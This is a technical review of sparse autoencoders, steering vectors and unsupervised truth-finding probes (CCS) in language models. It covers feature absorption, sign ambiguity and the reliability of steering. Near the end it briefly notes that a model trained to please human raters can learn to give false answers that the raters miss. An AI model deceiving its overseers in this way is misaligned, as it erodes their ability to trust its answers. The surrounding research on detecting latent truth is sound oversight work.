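| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

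On the artificial data, the last version agreed almost perfectly between runs. The test's design partly explains TopK's poor result, because the true weights could be negative and TopK had too few atoms to include every direction and its opposite. AbsTopK found similar dictionaries in each run, but two runs shared only about two thirds of their active atoms. When the researchers kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the disagreement in this case came mainly from the encoder.

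On the language model, by contrast, the overlap between runs fell even though the isometry penalty brought the dictionary closer to the condition. The version with the lowest error had the least consistent codes, with an overlap of 0.38, or about 22 shared atoms out of 40. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Their results support the theory where its assumptions hold by construction, but give little evidence that lowering error or improving isometry makes SAEs agree on real activations.

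Wang and colleagues go beyond agreement and give conditions for recovering a true dictionary. They assume that the data are exact sparse sums, that the true dictionary has a spark above 2m, that weights are non-negative, and that the atoms have a known order by frequency. Under these assumptions, any global minimum of their nested-dropout loss gives the true atoms in the right order. The result also needs sufficiently varied codes, because a feature that never occurs can't be recovered from the data, however large the spark is.

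Their artificial test used 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Random atoms almost certainly satisfy the spark condition, which makes the answer unique, but an ordinary SAE did not find it. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. An SAE trained with nested dropout reached 0.81, with less than a third of the reconstruction error, so the ordinary SAE had missed a better solution.

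Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that their training algorithm recovers all the features if the activations come from their statistical model and meet further conditions. In that model, activations are sums of a few unknown features with non-negative weights, and there can be more features than dimensions. The algorithm controls how often each latent is active by adjusting its bias, a number added before the non-linear function. They also applied an improved version to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and report more consistent features than other methods gave. The theorem applies to that language model only if its activations meet the same conditions.

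### Absorption

Even when sparsity determines a single dictionary, that dictionary can be wrong. The clearest case is a hierarchy of features, where one is present only when another is. For example, every input with the child feature "the word *short*" also has the parent feature "starts with S".

Suppose the parent feature, "starts with S", has the direction (1, 0), and the child feature, "is the word *short*", adds (0, 1). Words that start with S give the activation (1, 0), except for "short", which gives (1, 1). With the true directions as atoms, "short" needs two active latents. Replacing the second atom with (0.71, 0.71) lets one latent reconstruct "short" with a weight of 1.41. An encoder with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) produces exactly these codes, because the first latent gets an input of 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The first latent, which seemed to represent "starts with S", now fires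 on every word that starts with S except "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. The parent was present 25% of the time and the child 5%. Absorption therefore reduces the pair's average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and its average sum of weights from 0.30 to 0.27, with no loss of reconstruction.

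Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that both an absolute-value penalty and TopK favour absorption over the correct solution when reconstruction is equally good. With TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent. But reconstruction isn't equally good if the strengths of parent and child vary separately, because one atom can't rebuild all of their combinations. The parent's latent then has to stay partly active.

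The theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't rule out absorption either. Every active set that contains the true "short" atom also contains "starts with S", so the true dictionary violates the theorem's condition on co-occurrence. The absorbing dictionary doesn't violate it in this way, because its "short" latent can be active without its "starts with S" latent. Two runs could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and both learn the absorbing dictionary.

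In the simple example, activations alone can't show that absorption is a mistake. The same data could come from two features that never occur together, with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Deciding which account is correct requires evidence about how the network uses the directions.

Chanin and colleagues provide such evidence for one Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 identifies words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). It does not activate on "short", but latent 1085 does. The atom of latent 1085 has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S", but latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for answering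 "S", but had no significant effect after they removed the probe direction from its atom. The model was therefore using the parent's direction, which the "short" latent had absorbed.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It rose with wider and sparser dictionaries, reaching an average of about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues. The measure counts a token only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably misses many cases. But it depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and nobody has estimated how often it counts false cases. All of these tests concern first letters, and they work only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already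 moved the information to another token.

### Splitting and dictionary size

Larger dictionaries tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' work, one SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. They don't consider feature splitting a problem in itself, because the narrower latents are easy to recognize and can be more useful for some purposes.

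But splitting needn't reflect structure in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a test on points from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a final list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Their main experiments used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small.

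When latents from the larger dictionary were added to the smaller one, those with atoms unlike any already there usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to an existing atom tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. Replacing the existing atoms with these similar latents generally improved reconstruction and lowered L0. Larger dictionaries therefore add new information and also divide up existing information differently.

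Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every coloured shape with an L0 of 2. Nine atoms, one for each combination, can do it with an L0 of 1. Given enough latents, sparsity therefore favours a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if colour and shape are independent.

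They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first, treating each atom as an activation. The atom for "Einstein" was approximately a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The second SAE had 2,304 atoms, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance of 49,152 atoms from a GPT-2 dictionary. These results are good evidence that the units depend on dictionary size. They are weaker evidence that the smaller units are more basic, because almost half the variance is unexplained and decomposing the atoms doesn't show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts.

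Choosing a small dictionary doesn't avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with fewer latents than there are features merge correlated features, because this reduces reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Later designs

Newer SAEs change the training loss. Matryoshka SAEs divide the latents into nested groups and require the smaller groups to reconstruct activations alone. This discourages absorption, because a "starts with S" latent in the smallest group has to help reconstruct "short" without relying on a "short" latent in a later group. Jin and colleagues report that this design reduces both splitting and absorption but reconstructs less accurately. They also report that OrtSAE, which instead penalizes similarity between atoms, helps with absorption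 but not splitting.

Their own method, C²R, penalizes latents across a batch of activations. For each latent, it finds the one with the most similar atom. It takes the square root of each latent's summed squared weights over the batch, adds the two roots, and multiplies the result by the squared similarity of the atoms. Consider a batch with four activations of (1, 0) and one of (1, 1):

| Dictionary | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of the two square roots |
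|---|---|---|
| True atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) | 6 | √5 + √1 = 3.24 |
| Absorbing atoms: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) | 5.41 | √4 + √2 = 3.41 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, while the sum of square roots favours the true atoms. Multiplying by the similarity favours the true atoms more strongly, because they are perpendicular and incur no penalty. In general, the guarantee against absorption depends on a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs Jin and colleagues checked. They report less splitting and absorption without a loss of reconstruction quality. However, the method treats similar atoms as redundant, so it would also penalize two genuine features whose directions were close.

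Some measures of success are close to what these methods train for. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the average similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour to measure how far latents combine several features. An SAE that penalizes similar atoms tends to score well on this measure whether or not it has found the right features.

Artificial data with known features allow a more direct test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a large-scale version in *SynthSAEBench*, with hierarchies, correlations and superposition. They regard doing well on it as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on it at an L0 of 100. The average similarity between the true features and the SAE's atoms was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka, the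 design with the clearest built-in protection against absorption, scored lowest at 0.38, though it still explained 84% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from an earlier experiment, so better tuning might narrow these gaps.

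## A feature and its negation

Even when sparsity fixes the line along which an atom lies, it may not fix which way the atom points. If weights can be negative, both of these give the same contribution to an activation:

zd = (−z)(−d)

Replacing the atom d with −d and its weight z with −z leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and neither measure of sparsity depends on the sign of a weight. This holds for each atom separately, so a dictionary of n atoms has 2ⁿ equally good versions, or 1,024 for ten atoms.

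An SAE can use all of these versions only if its encoder can produce the negated weights. Negating an atom's encoder row changes the input to the activation function σ from u to −u. If σ is odd, meaning σ(−u) = −σ(u), this negates the weight. ReLU, JumpReLU and the usual form of TopK aren't odd, because they turn negative numbers into zeros. If a feature adds 2d to an activation, the atom −d would need a weight of −2, which these functions can't produce.

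Requiring non-negative weights fixes the sign by assumption, because each atom must then point in the direction its feature moves the activation from the offset b. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls this constraint a common but non-essential choice, which reflects the idea that components contribute in one direction.

### Choosing a baseline

The direction in which a feature moves the activation depends on the starting point, and training adjusts the offset too. Suppose that a feature is either present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0). Then

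b + zd = (b + d) + (1 − z)(−d)

On the left, the offset is the activation without the feature, and the atom d is active when the feature is present. On the right, the offset already includes the feature, and the atom −d is active when the feature is absent. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly with non-negative weights, but one latent represents "French" and the other "not French". The offset can include any subset of the features this way, so n binary features again allow 2ⁿ versions.

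Sparsity decides between the versions only by how often the feature occurs:

| Tokens with the feature | Average L0 with atom d | Average L0 with atom −d |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the rare feature, the latent for its absence would be active 99 times as often, so sparsity strongly favours d. For the feature on half of the tokens, the two versions are equally sparse. The sum of absolute weights gives the same results, because every active weight is 1. For a feature on 48% of tokens, the sparser version has only 0.04 fewer active latents per token on average, a difference that other pressures in training could easily outweigh.

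Sparsity therefore favours whichever side is rarer in the training text. If 90% of the text were French, sparsity would favour a latent for "not French", even though the network being studied was the same.

The choice affects experiments in which researchers delete a latent by setting its weight to zero, which returns the activation to the offset. This removes the feature if the atom is d, but inserts it if the atom is −d, because the offset is then b + d.

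When a feature's strength varies, putting the offset in the middle of the range can lower the average total weight. Suppose the strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. With the offset at 0, one atom is enough, and its average weight is 2. With the offset at 2, the SAE needs d for higher strengths and −d for lower ones, but the average total weight falls to 1.2. In general, the average total weight is the average distance between the strength and the offset, which is smallest when the offset is at the median. If the feature is absent from more than half of the tokens, the median is 0 and the SAE needs one atom; otherwise it may need two. Dorrell reaches the same conclusion for data that vary along a single line, with one latent for a variable that is zero more than half the time and two latents with opposite atoms for a denser one.

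### Opposite atoms in trained SAEs

If weights can't be negative, an axis with a meaning at each end, such as male and female, also needs two atoms, so one line uses two latents. An atom and its exact negative sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent and the dictionary has a spark of 2. That is too low for the classical theorems to guarantee unique codes, even with one active atom. Non-negative weights with a low L0 still give a unique code on a single line, but the theorems don't cover this case.

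Trained SAEs do contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite weights. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens. They compared each latent with every other by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by that of their decoder atoms, and took the highest product as the latent's score. A score near 1 means that some other latent is either nearly identical or nearly opposite in both the encoder and the decoder. They found no near-duplicates, so the high scores indicate opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and scores rose with density in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

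This pattern fits the argument about the median. To test whether the pattern was only a product of training, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect. The activations therefore contain signals that are rarely zero, although the split of each signal into two latents comes from the SAE.

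Some of these signals are clearly useful to the model. Some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Another pair tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. These quantities can be high or low, but there is no obvious state in which they are absent.

Opposite directions can also belong to unrelated features. Elhage, Hume and their co-workers trained small networks that stored unrelated sparse features in opposite pairs, which saved dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines SAEs trained on a toy model of this kind. One atom matched two features almost perfectly by absolute cosine similarity, but its cosine similarity to one of them was −0.9997. Its latent was active on every sample of the feature the atom pointed towards and on no sample of the opposite one. Five such pairs accounted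 for every feature that seemed recovered but had no causal effect. Comparing atoms by absolute cosine similarity makes sense when weights can be negative, but when they can't, it can count a feature as recovered even though no latent responds to it.

### AbsTopK

If non-negativity is what splits an axis in two, one remedy is to drop it. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, do this by deriving the common SAE encoders from an older algorithm for finding sparse codes. With a fixed dictionary, the best code minimizes

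½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse. The algorithm, called proximal gradient descent, alternates between two operations. It moves z a little in the direction that most reduces the reconstruction error, and then replaces the result u with the v that minimizes

½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

This second operation, the proximal step, makes the code sparser while keeping it close to u. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first operation gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), whose entries are the dot products of each atom with the centred activation. An SAE encoder does the same in one pass, but with a learned matrix in place of Dᵀ and a learned bias.

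The penalty then determines the function σ. Suppose that R counts the non-zero weights and forbids negative ones. Keeping a positive number u adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds ½u². Keeping u therefore gives a lower total only if u exceeds √(2λ), which is the rule for JumpReLU. Penalizing the sum of the weights instead gives ReLU with a shift of λ, and allowing at most k non-zero weights gives TopK. In all three cases, the ban on negative weights is a separate part of R.

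If negative weights are allowed, limiting the number of non-zero weights to k gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder computes (3, −5, 1, 0.5) and k is 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −5, 0, 0). Sparsity therefore doesn't require non-negative weights, but whether signed weights describe a network better is an empirical question.

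Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings. They give one example of a latent with positive weights on "man" and negative weights on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences, but don't show how common such latents are.

They report that AbsTopK did better across a suite of seven probing and steering tasks. In their detailed results for six of these tasks, over eight model layers, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. Its advantage was most consistent on spurious correlation removal, where it came first at all eight layers, by 0.03 to 0.07. This test measures how far deleting a few latents corrects a classifier that relies on an irrelevant property, such as gender when predicting a profession.

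AbsTopK also came close to the difference in means when steering models away from harmful answers. Steering raised the safety score of Qwen3-4B at layer 18 from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 80.6 with the difference in means and 78.2 with TopK. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.3 to 75.9, 75.8 and 75.2, respectively. In the other three settings, the difference in means scored at most one point higher on safety than AbsTopK. The difference in means needs labels, so matching it is a good result, but differences this small don't establish which method is better.

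Nelson and colleagues obtained less favourable results for AbsTopK. In their Pythia-160M tests described earlier, it had a higher reconstruction error than TopK but gave more consistent dictionaries. The same was true on the vision model DINOv2, where the error was 0.235 for AbsTopK and 0.217 for TopK. On spurious correlation removal with Pythia-160M, AbsTopK scored 0.330 and TopK scored 0.381, reversing the ranking that Zhu and colleagues report. Nelson and colleagues suggest that their training procedure may explain the difference in reconstruction. They also suspect that the correlation test favours TopK, because setting a latent to zero has a clear meaning when zero represents the absence of a concept.

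### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, allow signed weights without fixing how many latents are active. Their design extends the Gated SAE, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how large its weight is. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of the latent's atom with the centred activation, rescales and shifts it, and compares the result with an upper and a lower threshold. The weight is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one, and zero in between. The sparsity penalty applies only to the step that determines whether a latent is active, so it doesn't shrink the active weights.

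The expected saving follows from counting. Suppose a network has N features and a share p of them come in exactly opposite pairs. A non-negative SAE needs H = N latents. A signed one needs one latent for each of the (1 − p)N unpaired features and one for each of the pN/2 pairs:

(1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

For example, 10,000 features with a fifth of them in pairs need 9,000 signed latents. Each signed latent has three extra parameters on top of the d numbers in its atom (d is here the dimension of the activation). Ignoring a few other parameters, the signed SAE is smaller if

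(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d

which simplifies to p > 6/(d + 3). With 2,048 dimensions, the break-even share is 0.29%.

This threshold is low because three numbers are negligible next to 2,048, so passing it is weak evidence of how much a signed SAE saves. Nobody knows the true p for a language model. Wieciech and colleagues instead measured the share of trained latents that were active enough on both sides to estimate a scale for each side. That share ranged from 4% to 77%. They point out that it measures how the SAE uses its capacity and is not an estimate of p, because an SAE may put two unrelated features on one latent.

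In artificial data with 128 two-sided axes, the signed SAE with 128 latents matched the reconstruction error of a Gated SAE with 256. A Gated SAE with only 128 latents had an error about 30% higher and lost nearly all information about the negative sides.

For the tests on language models, the team trained SAEs at three sites in Pythia-1B and three in SmolLM3-3B. The table gives the explained variance of a signed SAE with 16,384 latents minus that of a Gated SAE, at an L0 of 64:

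| Site | Pythia-1B: Gated SAE with 32,768 latents | Pythia-1B: with 16,384 | SmolLM3-3B: with 32,768 | SmolLM3-3B: with 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| Attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The signed SAE matched an SAE twice its size, but at the MLP output, roughly three quarters or more of the larger SAE's latents were never active, compared with under 1% of the signed SAE's. The comparison at equal size therefore isolates the effect of signs better. It shows a clear gain at the MLP output and no gain elsewhere.

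Signed weights alone don't ensure good reconstruction. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents each, the signed gated design explained 74% of the variance, compared with 71% for the ordinary Gated SAE and 67% for AbsTopK. AbsTopK used a different kind of encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its fixed L0.

### Detectors and axes

These designs raise the question of whether a feature is more like a detector, which is either off or active to some degree, or more like an axis, with a meaning at each end.

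Word analogies support treating features as axes. Moving from "king" to "queen" and moving back follow the same line in opposite directions, and a difference in means also contrasts two groups. Zhu and colleagues argue from such cases that a non-negative code either splits a concept into two latents or loses one side of it. Dense signals such as position and output entropy also fit the description of features as axes well.

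Many other features have no natural opposite. For example, the absence of the Golden Gate Bridge from a text doesn't come in degrees. A weight of zero means that such a feature is absent, so a negative weight has no meaning. The outputs of ReLU neurons are likewise never negative, although the gated neurons in many newer models can produce outputs of either sign.

A signed latent can also represent a detector by never taking negative values, but it may combine two unrelated detectors. Suppose that two features are equally common, never occur together and have directions with cosine similarity c, where c is at most 0. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single atom for both leaves a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length unexplained. This share is a half for perpendicular directions, a quarter when c is −0.5 and zero for exact opposites. If a network represents unrelated sparse features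 in opposite directions, a signed SAE can therefore merge them without adding reconstruction error, while a non-negative SAE would keep them separate.

To test how often the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings, the same researchers sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides. Two language models read 12 passages for each side, without being told where each item came from, and classified the relation. The models agreed on 135 latents, classifying 2 (1.5%) as clear opposites and 64% as unrelated. The unrelated share was similar for random pairings of latents (65%), AbsTopK latents (59%) and nearly opposite pairs from a Gated SAE (63%). One of the few clear oppositions was between concrete, countable nouns and abstract plurals.

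The judges were not very reliable. Their agreement was moderate, and they recognized a relation between two sets of passages from the same side of a latent only 75% of the time. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents. Still, they did not find opposition clearly more often between the two sides of a latent than in random pairings, as they should have if opposition were common enough to justify treating latents in general as axes.

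Starting from meaning instead of direction also gives little support to the idea that opposite meanings lie at opposite ends of one axis. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the atoms of 20 pairs of latents with opposite descriptions were on average about as similar as random pairs. Most of the pairs whose atoms pointed most nearly in opposite directions had unrelated descriptions. In one pair with a cosine similarity of −0.99, one description was about the word "Great" in titles and the other was about questions of measurement. The machine-written descriptions could be wrong, especially for dense latents.

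But antonyms can differ along a single axis even if their atoms aren't opposite. Suppose "hot" and "cold" share the topic of temperature, which has the direction (1, 0), and warmth has the direction (0, 1). The atoms for "hot" and "cold" could then be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These atoms are perpendicular, but their difference lies exactly along the warmth axis. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against the claim that antonyms have opposite atoms, but not against an axis between them.

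An axis can also have real effects even if no one can name its meaning. Wieciech and colleagues pushed activations along a latent's atom to typical positive and negative extremes and compared the resulting changes in the model's next-token probabilities. Their score was the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. Signed latents averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because pushing either way disturbed the model similarly.

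Nearly opposite pairs from the Gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues take this as evidence that such a pair doesn't implement one axis. But two exactly opposite atoms allow the same changes to an activation as one signed atom, so the low scores probably mean that many of the matched atoms weren't close enough to opposite.

The evidence favours different formats for different features. Signals that are active most of the time often look like axes, and they appear as pairs of opposite latents because the weights are non-negative. For sparse features, non-negative weights are the safer default, because opposite directions often carry unrelated content.

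### Sign in steering

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If f(x) measures the behaviour, such as the model's preference for an honest answer over a dishonest one, a small step of size α along v changes it by about

f(x + αv) − f(x) ≈ α g·v

Here g is the gradient of f at x, the direction in which f increases fastest. Replacing v with −v reverses the change. Removing the activation's component along v, as in the refusal experiment, gives the same result for v and −v, so it can't show which way to steer.

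A vector with the wrong sign pushes the model towards the behaviour the researcher wants to avoid. This can happen with a principal component or a truth probe trained without labels, because neither has a fixed sign, but a few labelled examples are enough to correct it.

A vector that has the right sign on average but the wrong sign on particular inputs is harder to deal with. The gradient g depends on x, so g·v can be positive for one prompt and negative for another. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls inputs anti-steerable when steering moves the model's behavior in the unintended direction. In many of the datasets where this happened, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Negating the vector would only swap the inputs it helps with those it harms.

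An average can hide the fact that pairs of examples differ in opposite directions. If 60 of 100 pairs differ by d and the other 40 by −d, the difference in means is 0.2d, which points the right way for 60 pairs and the wrong way for 40. Scaling it to length 1 makes it look like any other steering vector.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven types moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual samples. No type was clearly best, and vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated.

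A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), ranks 36 datasets by how well steering works on 500 prompts outside the training pairs. In the six best datasets, the differences from individual training pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average. In the six worst, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average. Datasets with higher agreement tended to have fewer anti-steerable samples, so researchers can check for the problem before steering by measuring agreement among the training pairs. High agreement makes a wrong sign less likely on a new prompt but doesn't rule it out.

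Subtracting an SAE atom also may not produce an opposite if the atom is a one-sided detector, because no activation in training used its negative side. In a small test on Gemma-2-2B with the prompt "How are you?", adding the atom of a "sad" latent made 8 of 20 replies sadder. Subtracting the atom of a "happy" latent made 2 of 20 sadder and 3 happier, and left 15 unchanged. One possible explanation, as in the example of hot and cold, is that subtracting "happy" also subtracts whatever the two emotions share. The same caution applies to a common test of whether SAEs can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which Zhu and colleagues also use. The test sets the chosen latents to negative values whenever they are active, whereas deleting a feature would only set them to zero.

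The two ends of an axis may mean different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of opposite latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one text, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference.

The researchers steered towards each side of such pairs and asked a language model which side's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the model rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. The sign of these directions had a predictable effect within a text, but a researcher could not use a fixed description of either side to decide which way to steer in a different text.

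## Searching for truth without labels

A few labelled examples can determine the sign of a direction, but researchers may most want a truth direction for questions that nobody can label reliably. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters can learn to give false answers that the raters don't catch. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, correct feedback during training gives a model an incentive to answer honestly, but someone has to know which answers are correct to give that feedback.

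*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find truth inside a model using only the logical structure of truth. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. This criterion leaves the sign ambiguous, because it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". It also leaves the basis ambiguous, because many features other than truth satisfy it.

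### Contrast pairs and the two losses

The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers add "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another. The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. The researchers run the model on both and record an activation for each, usually at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each centred activation x into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true:

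p(x) = s(θ·x + b), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text. The second term, the confidence loss, discourages this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and takes a result above 0.5 as "yes".

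### Which side is true

Since 1 − s(u) = s(−u), negating θ and b replaces p with 1 − p for every text. The probe then answers every question the other way. The consistency loss stays the same, because

(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)

and squaring removes the minus sign. The confidence loss becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, then 1 − p⁺ is p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ is p⁺, so this loss doesn't change either. If they don't add up to 1, it can change:

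| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Its negation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Its negation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the second example, the loss is lower for the negated probe, which answers "no", but this has nothing to do with truth. The loss is lower for whichever version has outputs that add up to less than 1, because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. If the original probe's outputs had been 0.3 and 0.9, it would have answered "no", and the loss would still have been lower for its negation.

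The same bias appears in a probe that gives every text the same value. Roger (2023) notes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the best such value is 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. The flipped value, 0.6, has a loss of 0.4. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) correct the bias in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both versions of the second example then have a total loss of 0.05, and the sign ambiguity is exact because flipping any probe leaves its loss unchanged.

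Burns and colleagues scored each probe's predictions under both possible signs and reported the higher accuracy. A probe that is right 30% of the time therefore counts as 70% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. Choosing the sign by coin toss would give any probe an expected accuracy of 50%, so the reported figures measure how well a probe separates true from false once someone has identified which side is true.

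Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS. The comparison was with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly and shifts the threshold so that it gives both answers equally often. That method scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels scored 83.7%. (They tested a sixth model but left it out of the averages, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets.)

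Even 50% is too low a baseline, because if true and false statements form two well-separated groups, many random directions will mostly tell them apart. Choosing the better sign then turns 20% accuracy into 80%. Roger found that untrained random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but a CCS score is hard to interpret without the random-probe score next to it.

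The consistency loss may also contribute little. Burns and colleagues tried the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which doesn't use that loss, and it scored 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS.

### Conjunctions

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to fix the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Grass is green" in one group and "Snow is black" in the other. One statement must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group in which the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false group.

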